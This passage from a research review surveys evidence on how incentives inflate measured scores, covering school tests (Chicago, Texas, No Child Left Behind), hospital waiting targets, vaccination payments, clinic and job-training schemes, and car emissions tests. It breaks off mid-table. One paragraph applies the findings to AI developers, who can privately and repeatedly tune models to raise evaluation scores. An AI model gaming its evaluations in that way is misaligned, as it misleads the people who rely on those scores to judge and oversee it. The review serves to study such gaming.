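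Fryer's earlier draft, *Financial Incentives and Student Achievement* (2010), concluded that paying for inputs raised achievement and paying for results did not, but his 2011 paper treats that comparison as speculative. The trials could reliably detect only effects of 0.15 or more, so they may have missed smaller gains that would still have justified the cost. The 2010 draft also covered Washington, DC, where pupils earned money for attendance, good behaviour and similar conduct. The Institute of Education Sciences (2010), the research arm of the US education department, grouped that trial with Dallas as a test of inputs, and Education Week (2010) reported "moderate gains" there.

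The distinction between inputs and results can also be hard to draw. In *The Power and Pitfalls of Education Incentives*, Fryer (2022) lists a Houston programme among the input trials because it paid fifth graders $2 for each mathematics objective they mastered. But mastering an objective is closer to a result than reading a book is.

### Do pupils know how to raise their scores?

Fryer suggests that many pupils don't know which kinds of effort will earn the reward, though the usual incentive models assume that people do. A second grader knows how to read a book, but a seventh grader offered $50 for a perfect test may not know how to get a better score.

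His best evidence comes from researchers who followed twelve New York pupils and their families. After each test, the researchers asked what the pupils could do to earn more next time. The pupils liked the payments but found the question hard. They talked about reading the test questions more carefully or checking their answers. None mentioned studying harder, doing homework or asking a teacher for help.

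Twelve pupils are too few to settle the matter, and other explanations fit the same results:

- A reward several weeks away may not persuade a child to study today.
- Pupils may need good teaching before extra effort helps. In New York, fourth graders with more effective mathematics teachers seemed to gain more from the payments, but seventh graders showed the opposite pattern.
- Test results may depend so much on luck that effort seems pointless. The New York computer tests became harder as pupils answered correctly, and some pupils complained about questions on material they had never studied.

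The cities also differed in pupils' ages, the size of the payments and the tests used, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of paying for inputs. Some payments for results have worked. Fryer cites a trial by Bettinger (2010) in Coshocton, Ohio, which paid pupils in grades 3 to 6 for test scores and raised scores by 0.13 in mathematics, but not in reading, science or social studies. The Kenyan scholarship also paid for results, and girls there may not have needed to know how to improve because their parents and teachers could help.

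If pupils don't know how to improve, a larger reward won't solve that, but advice or teaching might. None of these trials varied the payment and pupils' knowledge separately.

### Does payment reduce interest in learning?

Some psychologists worry that pupils who are paid for schoolwork will lose interest in it and do less once the money stops. Laboratory experiments in the 1970s found such effects in some situations. In later reviews, Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) concluded that rewards often reduce interest, while Cameron, Banko and Pierce (2001) found the harm to be limited.

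Neither set of school trials found that rewards reduced pupils' intrinsic motivation. In Kenya, Kremer and colleagues asked pupils to choose between school activities, such as homework, and other activities, such as sport or fetching water. Pupils chose the school activity about 72% of the time in both the scholarship schools and the comparison schools. The girls' later exam results also give no sign that they stopped trying. In the American cities, Fryer surveyed pupils about how much they enjoyed an activity. The average difference between pupils who were offered payments and those who were not was only 0.02 standard deviations.

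The American result is weak evidence on whether payment harms interest, since payments that barely changed what pupils did may have been too weak to change how they felt. Many pupils also didn't answer the survey. In New York, the response rate was 58% in paid schools but only 27% in unpaid ones. The Kenyan survey covered only pupils who were at school that day. Lasting harm to interest would be easier to detect in a trial where payment clearly raised effort and researchers kept observing pupils after the payments ended.

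### Awards for reaching a fixed grade

Few of these trials paid pupils for reaching a fixed level of achievement. Other trials did, with larger sums:

- In Israel, high-school seniors could earn about $1,500 for obtaining the national school-leaving certificate. Angrist and Lavy (2009) found a positive overall effect that could be chance.
- At a Canadian university, some students could earn $1,000 for a C+ average and up to $5,000 for a B average. Angrist, Lang and Oreopoulos (2009) found small effects that could be chance.
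- At the University of Amsterdam, students could earn 227 or 681 euros for completing all first-year requirements on time. Leuven, Oosterbeek and van der Klaauw found little overall effect, but an earlier version of their study found that stronger students did better and weaker ones did worse.

The Amsterdam result only partly fits the threshold model, which doesn't explain why weaker students would do worse instead of just ignoring the prize.

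Non-randomised studies of American scholarships suggest how students can reach a grade target without learning more. Kremer and colleagues cite research on New Mexico, where students eligible for a state scholarship got better grades but completed fewer credits, which suggests they took fewer courses to protect their averages. After Georgia introduced a similar scholarship, the number of students completing a full course load fell by 12% and summer enrolment rose by 22%. But high-school seniors' average scores on the SAT college entrance test rose by almost 40 points, so the scholarship may have encouraged learning before college.

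Most of the payments in this section were small, and the recipients were children, students or poor families with little control over how they were measured. Dallas pupils had one attempt at each quiz, and outside monitors supervised the Kenyan exams. An AI developer with millions of dollars at stake can hire specialists to work out what raises a score, and can often test its models privately as many times as it likes. The weak response of New York pupils is therefore no reason to expect the same from a developer.

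## School tests with stakes, checked against tests without them

The bonus trials covered at most a few hundred schools each. In the 1990s, some American states and cities began to reward or punish all their schools for test scores, and a federal law later required every state to do so. These policies left no randomly chosen control group, so many researchers instead compared gains on the tests with stakes to gains on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test with no consequences for pupils or schools.

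### How the comparison works

Amrein and Berliner (2002) argue in *The Impact of High-Stakes Tests on Student Academic Performance* that NAEP can serve as an audit measure because it tests much of the same material as the states' own exams. It is also hard to prepare for. A national panel decides what it covers, trained staff, not the pupils' own teachers, give it, and each pupil in a sample of schools answers only some of the questions. No pupil or school gets a score, so pupils may not try very hard, but Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) argue in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* that this shouldn't bias comparisons over time if effort stays about the same.

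Changes in who takes NAEP are harder to account for. Kentucky's NAEP reading scores rose in 1998, but according to Stanford's Hoover Institution, the share of pupils left out of the sample had grown from 4% to 10%. Education Week reported in 1999 that a government-backed review had estimated scores for the missing pupils. A critic replied that the estimates were too high for pupils with disabilities.

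The comparison also needs a common unit, because a pass rate depends on where the pass mark is. If every pupil improves by 0.3 standard deviations, the pass rate rises from 50% to 62% when the pass mark is at the average, but only from 93% to 96% when it is 1.5 standard deviations below the average. Fuller, Gesicki and colleagues report in *Is the No Child Left Behind Act Working?* (2006) that Alabama counted 77% of its fourth graders as proficient readers in 2003, compared with 22% on NAEP. That gap could come entirely from an easier pass mark, so evidence of inflation has to come from state scores that rise faster than NAEP scores.

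### State gains that NAEP did not match

Kentucky's state test, introduced in 1992, was supposed to encourage higher-order thinking. Fuller and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Koretz and Barron, who found that fourth-grade reading scores on it rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation in two years, while NAEP reading scores did not change. The state test gain was large enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to the 77th percentile.

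Kentucky used different versions of the test each year, so memorised questions can't explain the whole gain. Teachers surveyed for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) credited their schools' early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to better knowledge or skills. Koretz and Barron also found that elementary teachers moved mathematics and science lessons into the grades where the state tested those subjects, which can raise scores even if pupils learn no more over their whole time at school.

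Klein and colleagues compared scores on the Texas state test, TAAS, with scores on NAEP. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on TAAS rose by 0.31 standard deviations for white pupils, 0.39 for Hispanic pupils and 0.49 for black pupils. On NAEP, the gains were only 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for Hispanic and black pupils, about the same as the gains nationwide. The pattern was similar in eighth-grade mathematics, where TAAS gains were very large and NAEP gains were only slightly above the national ones.

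Fourth-grade mathematics was the exception. Texas pupils gained between 0.25 and 0.43 on NAEP from 1992 to 1996, substantially more than pupils elsewhere, but they gained even more on TAAS.

The two tests also differed on the gap between white and black pupils, which shrank on TAAS but widened slightly on NAEP. Schools with many poor pupils may have done more test preparation, which would narrow the gap only on TAAS. TAAS was also so easy that some strong pupils had little room to improve.

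Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after TAAS. The table shows how closely results on different tests matched, on a scale from 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect match).

| Tests compared | Correlation between pupils' scores | Correlation between school averages |
|---|---|---|
| Two unrewarded tests: science and written-answer mathematics | 0.55 | 0.78 |
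| TAAS mathematics and written-answer mathematics | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| TAAS mathematics and TAAS reading | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Pupils who did well on TAAS mathematics also tended to do well on the other mathematics test, but schools' average scores on the two tests were almost uncorrelated. This could happen if some schools prepared their pupils for TAAS much more than others did. The 20 schools were not representative of the state, and with so few of them, a true correlation of about 0.4 could appear as zero. Even so, the true correlation is very unlikely to be as high as the one between the two unrewarded tests.

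Jacob (2007), in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, found considerable score inflation in several states with quite different tests. He also compared individual TAAS and NAEP questions. TAAS scores rose faster, and NAEP's written answers and occasional use of calculators did not explain why. Differences in the skills and formats tested explained the faster rise for fourth graders but not for eighth graders.

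### Which questions Chicago pupils got better at

Chicago introduced two thresholds in 1996–97. Pupils in grades 3, 6 and 8 had to reach about the 20th percentile nationally in reading and mathematics to move up a grade. The city also put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils met the national average in reading, and staff at those schools could lose their jobs. Both rules used the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice test that the city had given for years.

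Jacob (2002), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, compared Chicago's scores on the test used in its accountability policy with those of other large midwestern cities. He estimated that the policy raised Chicago's scores by about 0.35 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.25 in reading. Chicago pupils also took a state test, also multiple-choice, that the policy did not use. Scores on the state test were already rising before the policy, and afterwards they rose no faster than the earlier trend predicted.

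Jacob then looked at identical Iowa questions given before and after the policy. The table shows the change in the percentage of pupils who answered correctly.

| Type of question | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Mathematics: basic skills, such as calculation | 3.9 |
| Mathematics: complex skills, such as estimation and word problems | 1.7 |
| Reading: first fifth of the test | 3.6 |
| Reading: last fifth of the test | 6.7 |

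Results on calculations with fractions improved by almost 5.7 points, while results on problems with several steps barely improved. Basic skills made up more of the Iowa test than of the state test, so teachers had apparently moved lesson time towards the skills the city rewarded. Their pupils did get better at fractions, but a gain in the overall mathematics score exaggerates how much they improved at mathematics as a whole.

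In reading, the gains did not depend on the skill tested, but they were largest near the end of the test, where pupils had previously tended to give up, which suggests that pupils tried harder. If so, earlier scores had understated what pupils could do, and part of the gain came from measuring the same ability more fully. Random guessing could explain no more than 10% to 15% of the gains.

Science and social studies scores rose too, but only a quarter to a half as much as reading and mathematics scores. The share of pupils in special education, many of whom did not count towards the ratings, rose from 11.6% to 13.9%. Schools also held back more pupils in grades without a promotion rule, which gave those pupils an extra year to prepare for the next threshold.

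The state test is an imperfect check on the Iowa test because it had stakes of its own. Local newspapers had long used its results to compare schools, and from 1995 the state used them to put weak schools on a watch list. If schools had inflated their state scores earlier and then turned their attention to the Iowa test, that inflation would have faded, which could have hidden some real learning.

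### No Child Left Behind

The federal No Child Left Behind Act, signed in January 2002, brought similar rules to the whole country. States had to test pupils in grades 3 to 8 every year and judge schools by the share who reached proficiency, a standard each state could set for itself. *High-Stakes Testing and Student Achievement* (Nichols, Glass and Berliner, 2005) describes the penalties, which grew harsher each year a school missed its target. After two years the school had to let pupils transfer, and after five it could face a state takeover or the replacement of most of its staff.

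NAEP mathematics scores had been rising since the 1980s, so a further rise after 2002 would not show that No Child Left Behind worked. In *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement*, Dee and Jacob (2009) therefore compared states that already rated schools by test scores, where the law changed less, with states that had to start. If scores rose 0.1 above their earlier trend in the first group and 0.3 in the second, for example, the estimated effect of the law would be 0.2.

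| Grade and subject | Estimated effect on NAEP by 2007 |
|---|---|
| Grade 4 mathematics | 0.22 standard deviations |
| Grade 8 mathematics | Some gains, especially among low achievers |
| Grade 4 reading | No evidence of a gain |
| Grade 8 reading | No evidence of a gain |

The fourth-grade mathematics effect would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. It appeared on a test that no school had a reason to coach for, so it is good evidence of real learning. In a later paper, *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Students, Teachers, and Schools*, Dee and Jacob (2010) add that younger pupils from disadvantaged backgrounds benefited most.

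These estimates don't include gains on the states' own tests, so they can't show how inflated those gains were. They also miss any effect the law had equally on both groups of states. Anything else that changed in only one group after 2002 could bias them.

Nichols and colleagues reached a much more negative conclusion from partly similar results. They rated the pressure that testing put on schools in 25 states and compared the ratings with NAEP scores from 1990 to 2003. More pressure brought no gains in reading. In fourth-grade mathematics, they found a weak link between increases in pressure and later gains. They thought drilling might explain the link, because primary-school mathematics is much the same across the country.

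Drilling may well have contributed. But drilling that also raises NAEP scores has taught pupils something they can use on another test, so not all of the gain is inflation. Klein and colleagues also found Texas's best NAEP results in fourth-grade mathematics. One likely reason is that children learn mathematics mostly at school, while reading depends more on their families.

### Pupils near the pass mark

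Neal and Schanzenbach checked whether Chicago schools concentrated on pupils just below the pass mark, first after the city's 1996 policy and again after No Child Left Behind. They compared fifth graders tested just after each change with similar fifth graders tested just before it. Pupils in the middle of the range gained in reading and mathematics, the weakest did not, and the evidence for the strongest was mixed.

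Jacob found a similar but milder pattern under the 1996 policy. Pupils between the 10th and 50th percentiles gained more than their weaker and stronger classmates. But the school's distance from probation mattered more than the pupil's percentile. In sixth-grade mathematics, pupils in the lowest-scoring schools gained 0.16 standard deviations more than comparable pupils in the highest-scoring ones. Many schools seem to have changed what they taught everyone, which would limit how far teachers could favour particular pupils.

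These studies used scores on the rewarded tests, so they show which groups' scores rose but not how much of each rise reflected learning. The weakest pupils in Chicago may have learned less than before, or they may have learned about as much but missed the coaching that others got.

### Altered marks and answer sheets

Teachers can also move a pupil over a pass mark without teaching anything. High-school pupils in New York State take the Regents exams, where 65 is usually a pass, and for many years teachers marked their own schools' papers. Without interference, about as many pupils should get 64 as 65. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019) found far too few marks just below the pass mark and far too many just above it. They estimated that teachers had raised about 40% of the marks that would have fallen just short.

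The pattern faded after the state stopped schools from re-marking papers that had narrowly failed, and disappeared once New York City stopped schools from marking their own pupils' exams. Dee, Dobbie and colleagues used these reforms to estimate how the extra marks affected pupils. A raised mark made a pupil about 17 percentage points more likely to graduate but about 10 points less likely to take advanced courses, apparently because some pupils moved on without learning the basics well enough.

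Many teachers probably changed marks just to help pupils who had missed the threshold by a point or two. School ratings and teacher bonuses did not seem to explain the practice. The threshold still determined which marks teachers changed, since raising a 57 to a 60 would not have helped the pupil.

In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt looked for Chicago teachers who had altered answer sheets. They searched for classrooms where scores rose unusually sharply and then fell the next year, and where the answers also formed a suspicious pattern, such as many pupils giving the same string of answers to hard questions after getting easier ones wrong. They estimated that serious cheating took place in at least 4% to 5% of elementary classrooms each year.

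The city later retested a sample of classrooms under closer supervision. Scores fell steeply in the classrooms that Jacob and Levitt had identified as suspicious, but hardly at all in classrooms that had made large gains without odd answer patterns. The retest distinguished cheating from good teaching, but it could not detect coaching, which would have raised retest scores too.

Cheating became substantially more common after Chicago introduced its policy, but Jacob and Levitt concluded that the increase explained an extremely small part of the city's gains.

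### The same Texas system at two thresholds

Researchers can also judge a score gain by what happens to the pupils as adults. *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings*, by Deming, Cohodes and colleagues, links the test scores of 887,713 pupils who entered Texas high schools between 1995 and 1999 to state records of college attendance and of earnings at age 25.

Texas rated high schools by the percentage of tenth graders who passed basic exams in reading, writing and mathematics. It also calculated pass rates for white, black, Hispanic and poor pupils, where each group made up at least 10% of the school. The lowest pass rate of any group in any subject decided the rating, and it was nearly always in mathematics.

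A school needed a pass rate of 25% in 1995 to avoid the lowest rating, "Low-Performing", and the requirement rose by 5 points a year to 50% in 2000. Schools that fell short faced an evaluation that could lead to dismissals or closure. A higher rating, "Recognized", required 70% at first and 80% from 1998. Schools that earned it got good publicity and sometimes a bonus of up to $5,000.

Deming and colleagues predicted each school's pass rate from its pupils' backgrounds and eighth-grade scores. Because the requirement rose over time, a school with a predicted rate of 35% was safe in 1995, had an even chance of passing in 1997 and was very likely to fail in 1998. The researchers could therefore compare pupils from years when a school was at risk with similar pupils from years when the same school was safe. They counted all pupils under their first high school, so a school could not improve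 its result by getting weak pupils to leave.

| | Schools at risk of "Low-Performing" | Schools close to "Recognized" |
|---|---|---|
| Tenth-grade mathematics | Scores 0.05 standard deviations higher | No effect |
| Mathematics courses | Pupils completed more | Low-scoring pupils completed fewer |
| College | 0.6 points more attended a four-year college; 0.37 points more got a degree | Low-scoring pupils less likely to finish college |
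| Earnings at 25 | About 1% higher | Lower for low-scoring pupils |

Across all pupils, 28% attended a four-year college and 13% got a degree, so the average benefits at the lower threshold were modest. But almost all of the benefits went to pupils with low eighth-grade scores, so they must have been larger for that group. In Chicago, the weakest pupils had gained nothing. The results may differ because the Texas exam was easy enough for many low scorers to pass. Of those who had failed an eighth-grade exam, 40% passed tenth-grade mathematics on their first attempt.

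Coaching alone probably does not explain the gains at the lower threshold, because pupils also completed more mathematics courses, including some beyond the level of the exam. Mathematics pass rates had begun to rise before schools came under threat, which makes that result less certain, but college attendance and earnings showed no such earlier trend.

Schools close to the higher rating seem instead to have mainly found ways to stop low-scoring pupils from counting toward their rating, according to *When Does Accountability Work?*, Education Next's account of the research. Deming and colleagues found strong but not conclusive evidence that schools did this by placing such pupils in special education, which exempted them from the exam. These pupils then took less mathematics and did worse as adults.

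Simple arithmetic may help explain the difference. If a school is short of its target by a certain number of passes, the number of failing pupils it would have to exempt is that shortfall divided by the required pass rate:

| Required pass rate | Exemptions needed to make up for one missing pass |
|---|---|
| 25% | 4 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 80% | 1.25 |

A school with 100 pupils and 20 passes would have to exempt 20 pupils to reach a 25% pass rate, or help 5 more to pass. A school with 75 passes could reach 80% by exempting only 7. Exempting pupils is therefore a much more efficient way to game a high threshold than a low one. The consequences also differed, so a school threatened with closure had more reason to attempt major changes than one hoping for a better label.

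In the study, pressure from the lower threshold raised mathematics scores by only 0.05 standard deviations. That is far less than the statewide TAAS gains that Klein and colleagues questioned, so the study does not show that those gains were real. All the pupils also attended school under the same rating system, so comparing them cannot show whether Texas would have done better without ratings.

### Stakes or lax security?

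Phelps concludes in *The Source of Lake Wobegon* that cheating and lax security inflate test scores, whatever the stakes. The title refers to a fictional town where all the children are above average. In 1987, John Cannell, a doctor in West Virginia, reported that elementary pupils in every American state scored above the national average on commercial achievement tests. Phelps points out that nearly all those tests had no formal consequences. Schools often ran them without outside supervision, and some used the same questions for years.

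Cannell's findings show that scores can be inflated without formal stakes, because administrators still want good publicity. Phelps also found that states with high-stakes exams tended to have tighter security. His attempt to separate the effects of stakes and security is much weaker. In his statistical analysis of 20 states, commercial test scores were about 6.5 percentage points less inflated in states with a high-stakes exam, a difference that could be due to chance. But the stakes applied to a different test, so the result cannot show whether stakes inflate scores on the test that carries them. Tighter security had no clear effect either. Phelps acknowledges that the analysis was not a good test of Cannell's explanation, because some states may have reported the security of a different exam.

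Phelps also objects to comparisons between mismatched tests. In the 1991 study by Koretz and colleagues, pupils did worse on their district's old test than on its new one. He says there is no reason to expect equal scores on tests with different content, and notes that the researchers never named the district or explained what the stakes were.

Chicago provides a better test of both objections. The city used the Iowa test before and after it introduced consequences, and scores jumped only afterwards. Cheating explained very little of the jump. The Iowa and state tests had always differed in content, so that difference alone cannot explain why their trends suddenly separated in 1997. The pattern fits a change in what teachers taught and how hard pupils tried. But Phelps is right that part of such a gap may be real learning that the other test doesn't cover, as with fractions in Chicago.

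Phelps also argues that coaching has little effect, citing a review of 21 published comparisons. In that review, coaching raised scores on the SAT college entrance test by 0.09 standard deviations in the verbal section and 0.16 in mathematics. Those gains are small for a student who has paid for a course, but 0.16 is almost half of Chicago's estimated gain in mathematics, and schools have far more time to prepare pupils than commercial courses do.

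The New York evidence supports Phelps more strongly. The exams still decided who could graduate after the marking reforms, yet the excess of marks just above 65 disappeared, so better security was enough to stop that form of manipulation. Better security would have done much less in Chicago, where teachers could raise scores without breaking any rule by spending more time on calculation and less on word problems.

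## Hospital, vaccination, job-training and car-emission targets

In schools, the audit measure was usually another test. In other fields, researchers have checked targets against outcomes that matter in themselves, such as patient deaths, childhood vaccinations and the fuel cars burned.

### England's four-hour limit

From 2004, emergency departments in England had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered the figure to 95% in 2010. Managers could lose their jobs over poor results. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed 95% in any week also paid a fine of $300 for each patient who stayed more than four hours, about twice what it earned for treating an average emergency patient.

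*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) cites official figures showing that the share of patients who spent more than four hours in the emergency department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. Patients reported a smaller improvement. In 2004–05, 77% of those surveyed said they had left within four hours, up from 69% two years earlier, while the official figure was 96%. Patients may misjudge a wait or count it from a different moment, so manipulation may not explain the whole gap, but nobody systematically audited the hospitals' figures.

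Bevan and Hood describe five responses that they count as gaming:

- Departures peaked at the four-hour mark.
- Hospitals brought in extra staff for the period when the government measured waits.
- They cancelled planned operations during that period.
- They kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours.
- To meet a related 12-hour limit on waits for a bed, they put trolleys in hallways and called them beds.

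Some of these responses were worse for patients than others. Extra staff temporarily sped up care, whereas cancelling operations moved the delay to other patients. Queuing ambulances improved the figures without helping anyone, and could delay help for the next caller. The peak at four hours is harder to interpret, because it could come from falsified times or from staff hurrying to finish.

One hospital's eye clinic met a target for new outpatient appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which did not count towards the target. As a result, at least 25 patients lost vision over two years.

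### Deaths after shorter waits

Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, used the peak at four hours to estimate what the limit did for patients. They had records of 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013, linked to death records. Every hospital faced the same limit, and no systematic data on waits existed from before it, so they had no comparison group. Instead, they worked from the shape of the data:

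1. They counted how many patients left in each 10-minute interval after arrival.
2. They fitted a smooth curve to the intervals before 180 minutes and after 400, where the limit should have made little difference. The curve gave an estimate of how many patients would have left in each interval in between if there had been no limit.
3. They compared this estimate with the actual departures. The surplus just before 240 minutes matched the shortfall afterwards, and so gave the number of patients whom staff had moved forward.
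4. They calculated the death rate to expect among patients who left between 180 and 240 minutes, given this mixture, and compared it with the actual rate.

The last step matters because patients who stay longer tend to be sicker. Suppose 70% of the patients leaving in that hour would have left then anyway and have a 2.5% risk of death, while the other 30% would have stayed longer and have a 3.5% risk. The expected death rate is then 2.8%. If only 2.4% die, the limit has apparently prevented 4 deaths per 1,000 patients, or one in seven of the expected deaths.

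Those risks are invented, but the real result was similar. Deaths within 30 days were 0.4 percentage points, or 14%, lower than expected, and deaths within a year were 3% lower. The limit shortened waits by an average of 21 minutes for patients who left after 180 to 400 minutes, and by 59 minutes for those whose departure staff moved from after the four-hour mark to before it.

If staff had moved only the healthiest patients forward, deaths would have seemed to fall even if faster treatment had no benefit. To check for this, Gruber and colleagues repeated the calculation with characteristics that faster treatment cannot change. They found no sign of selection by age or by arrival by ambulance. The patients moved forward had slightly worse medical histories than the rest, which would make the fall in deaths look smaller than it was. Staff also had few patients to choose from, since a department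 typically had only three or four near the limit at once.

Falsified times can't explain much of the peak. Genuine waiting times should end in each digit from 0 to 9 about equally often, and departures from that pattern suggested that staff had miscoded fewer than 1% of records. Almost a quarter of hospitals also missed the target by less than two percentage points in 2011–12, although altering a few more records would have spared them the fines.

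The limit did distort medical decisions. Doctors admitted about 12% more of the affected patients to a ward, but the extra patients received hardly any more treatment there, which suggests they were admitted to meet the limit. Total treatment costs rose by about 5%. The extra admissions probably did not cause the fall in deaths. Deaths fell most for the diagnoses where waits fell most, even though extra admissions were no more common there. When wards were crowded, doctors made fewer extra admissions, but deaths fell by about the same amount.

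These estimates describe what would happen if the government dropped the limit but hospitals kept the same staff and computer systems. They leave out any benefit from the staff and tracking systems that hospitals added to meet the target, as well as harm to people waiting for an ambulance and to patients with cancelled operations.

Other evidence on deaths is mixed. HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission* describes a study of more than 5 million patients in England from 2016 to 2018, which found one extra death for every 82 patients who waited six to eight hours for admission. Overloading could cause both long waits and worse care, so that figure may overstate the harm from waiting itself. Australia also introduced a four-hour target, and Open Forum reports that crowding fell there but the effect on deaths remained unclear.

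### Payments for vaccinated children

Gavi, an international alliance that funds vaccination in poor countries, paid governments $20 for each additional child they reported as having had three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough.

Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation*, compared those records with household surveys. In 51 countries that received the payments, governments reported 13.9 million additional vaccinated children up to 2006. The survey-based estimate was 7.4 million, with a margin of error from 5.7 to 9.2 million, so nearly half of the reported gain was score inflation. At $20 a child, governments would have earned $150 million based on the survey estimate, but Gavi had paid out $290 million. After adjusting for lasting differences between countries and worldwide changes over time, Lim and colleagues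 also found that the gap between official and survey figures widened when countries received the payments.

Some of the excess may have been honest error, such as clinics counting the same dose twice. *Estimation of Ethiopia's immunization coverage* cites audits that Gavi commissioned between 2001 and 2005. In 20 of 47 countries, the auditors found no clinic record for at least a fifth of the reported doses. Sandefur and Glassman (2015), in *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, however, cite the vaccination payments as a case of governments misreporting to foreign donors. According to the Center for Global Development, six countries overstated their gains by a factor of four, while eight understated them.

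Gavi disputed the size of the problem, and its *Immunisation services support ISS update* puts the possible overpayment at $30–40 million, in eight countries. It objects that Lim and colleagues counted start-up grants as rewards, included two countries that had never received a reward, and used a statistical model to fill large gaps in the surveys. The point about grants weakens the comparison with $290 million. But Gavi calculated its own figure from World Health Organization and UNICEF estimates, which Lim and colleagues had also found to be higher than the surveys supported. Even by its own figure, Gavi would have paid for 1.5 to 2 million vaccinations that may not have happened.

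Gavi suspended the payments and asked independent experts to review them. Gavi reports in *Update immunisation services support ISS* that it then resumed payments to all but seven countries and found no misuse of the money. The experts advised Gavi to base rewards on the WHO and UNICEF estimates, and to take into account the share of children vaccinated as well as the number.

*Has Gavi lived up to its promise?* uses household surveys to estimate that Gavi's support raised coverage with this vaccine by 8.2 percentage points, though the true figure could be between 2.5 and 14. That support included much more than the $20 payments, so the estimate can't show whether paying for results achieved more than a plain grant would have.

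### Payments to clinics in Rwanda

*Effect on maternal and child health services in Rwanda* (2011), by Basinga, Gertler and colleagues, reports a trial that compared payment for results with ordinary funding at 166 health facilities. In 2006, 80 of them began to receive payments for the services they provided and the quality of their care, while the others kept their traditional funding for about two years. Districts were assigned at random, although an abstract of the working paper, *Impact of paying primary health centers for performance in Rwanda*, calls the evaluation "quasi-experimental". Because whole districts were assigned together, chance differences between districts matter more than they would if each facility had been assigned separately.

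The researchers surveyed 2,158 households as well as the facilities, so they did not have to rely on what clinics claimed. They also separated the effect of the incentive from that of the extra money, as the Malawian cash-transfer trial had done for families.

| Service | Effect of payment for results |
|---|---|
| Births in a health facility | Large increase |
| Preventive visits by young children | Large increase |
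| Quality of prenatal care | 0.16 standard deviations higher |
| Number of prenatal visits | No effect found |
| Vaccination | No effect found |

The measure of prenatal quality covered how closely staff followed national guidelines during a visit, not whether mothers or babies were healthier. The payments worked best for services that paid well and took little effort, according to ENN's *Effects of performance payments to health workers in Rwanda*. A clinic earned only $0.09 for a woman's first prenatal visit and $0.37 if she completed four. The World Bank suggests this was too little to make staff look for the few women who never came.

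This pattern fits the multitask model, but clinics were also paid for the services that did not improve, so they were not simply neglecting unrewarded services. The trial can't show that a higher rate would have brought in more pregnant women, because the payment rates themselves were not randomized.

### When British family doctors lost some payments

Since 2004, the United Kingdom's Quality and Outcomes Framework has paid family doctors extra based on how their practices score on indicators of good care. In *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives*, Minchin, Roland and colleagues used electronic patient records from 2010 to 2017 to track 12 indicators that lost their payments in 2014 and 6 that kept them.

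Recorded quality declined after the payments stopped, but doctors wrote the records that had determined their pay. According to Pulse Today, one indicator that lost payment was whether the practice had documented lifestyle advice to patients with high blood pressure. If a doctor still gives the advice but no longer records it, the score falls just as it would if the advice had stopped. The earlier score may also have been too high if doctors recorded advice after only a passing remark.

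Blood tests are more informative, because a practice can't record a new cholesterol result unless someone takes a sample. The University of Dundee's *Removal of GP incentives associated with decline in quality of care* quotes one of the researchers, who said that changes in documentation might explain some of the decline, but that falls in measures involving laboratory tests suggested that care itself had changed. So payment had probably led doctors to test more, but fewer tests don't necessarily mean worse health.

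Scotland abolished the scheme in 2016 and kept collecting data on some indicators for three more years. Medical Xpress (2023) describes a study that compared 16 of these indicators with the same ones in England, where payments continued, and linked the end of payments to a decline in quality. The comparison allows for trends that affected both countries, but not for differences in documentation, because only English doctors still had a financial reason to keep complete records.

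### Choosing when a trainee counts

An accurate record can also mislead if the person it is used to judge chooses when to make it. Under the US federal Job Training Partnership Act, training centres could earn awards for results such as the share of trainees who had jobs when they left the programme. Managers had some freedom over when to report that a trainee had left.

Suppose the standard is 60%, and 55 of the 100 people who have finished training have jobs. If the manager reports all 100, the centre misses the standard with 55%. If the manager keeps 10 jobless trainees enrolled until next year, the centre passes with 55 out of 90, or 61%. Every report is accurate, but the score rises without anyone having learned more. A centre that is certain to miss this year's standard has the opposite incentive, to report all its jobless trainees now so that they don't count against it next year.

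Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An empirical investigation of gaming responses to explicit performance incentives*, asked whether this strategic reporting changed only the reported figures or also took staff time away from useful work. They found that it harmed the programme's true goal. Gaming can therefore do harm beyond making the score misleading, as in the earlier worked example where gaming and real effort competed for the same time.

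In *A General Test of Gaming*, Courty and Marschke looked for gaming another way, by comparing how closely a performance measure correlated with the programme's true goal before and after the measure began to count for awards. The correlation weakened, as expected if managers were gaming the measure. The test can reveal gaming that managers hide, but it doesn't measure how much scores are inflated. If every centre used the timing trick to add exactly 6 points, the correlation would stay the same.

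*Performance Standards and Improving Government Performance* cites a 2002 report by the US government's audit office, which found that such gaming persisted in federal training programmes and affected who got access to them.

### Cars in the laboratory and on the road

The European Union limits the average carbon dioxide emissions of the new cars that each manufacturer sells. For years it measured those emissions in a laboratory test with a fixed driving cycle. In *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, Reynaert and Sallee (2021) compared laboratory ratings with fuel use on the road, using records of millions of filling-station visits. According to their summary for the Cato Institute, cars from the 2014 model year burned on average over 50% more fuel on the road than in the test. About 65% of the improvement in laboratory fuel economy since the policy began did not occur on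 the road.

The campaign group Transport & Environment reached a similar result in *Ending the cheating and collusion*. It reports that laboratory emissions fell by 31% between 2000 and 2017, while the gap between laboratory and road grew from 9% to 42%. With laboratory emissions in 2000 set at 100, its figures work out as follows:

| | 2000 | 2017 | Change |
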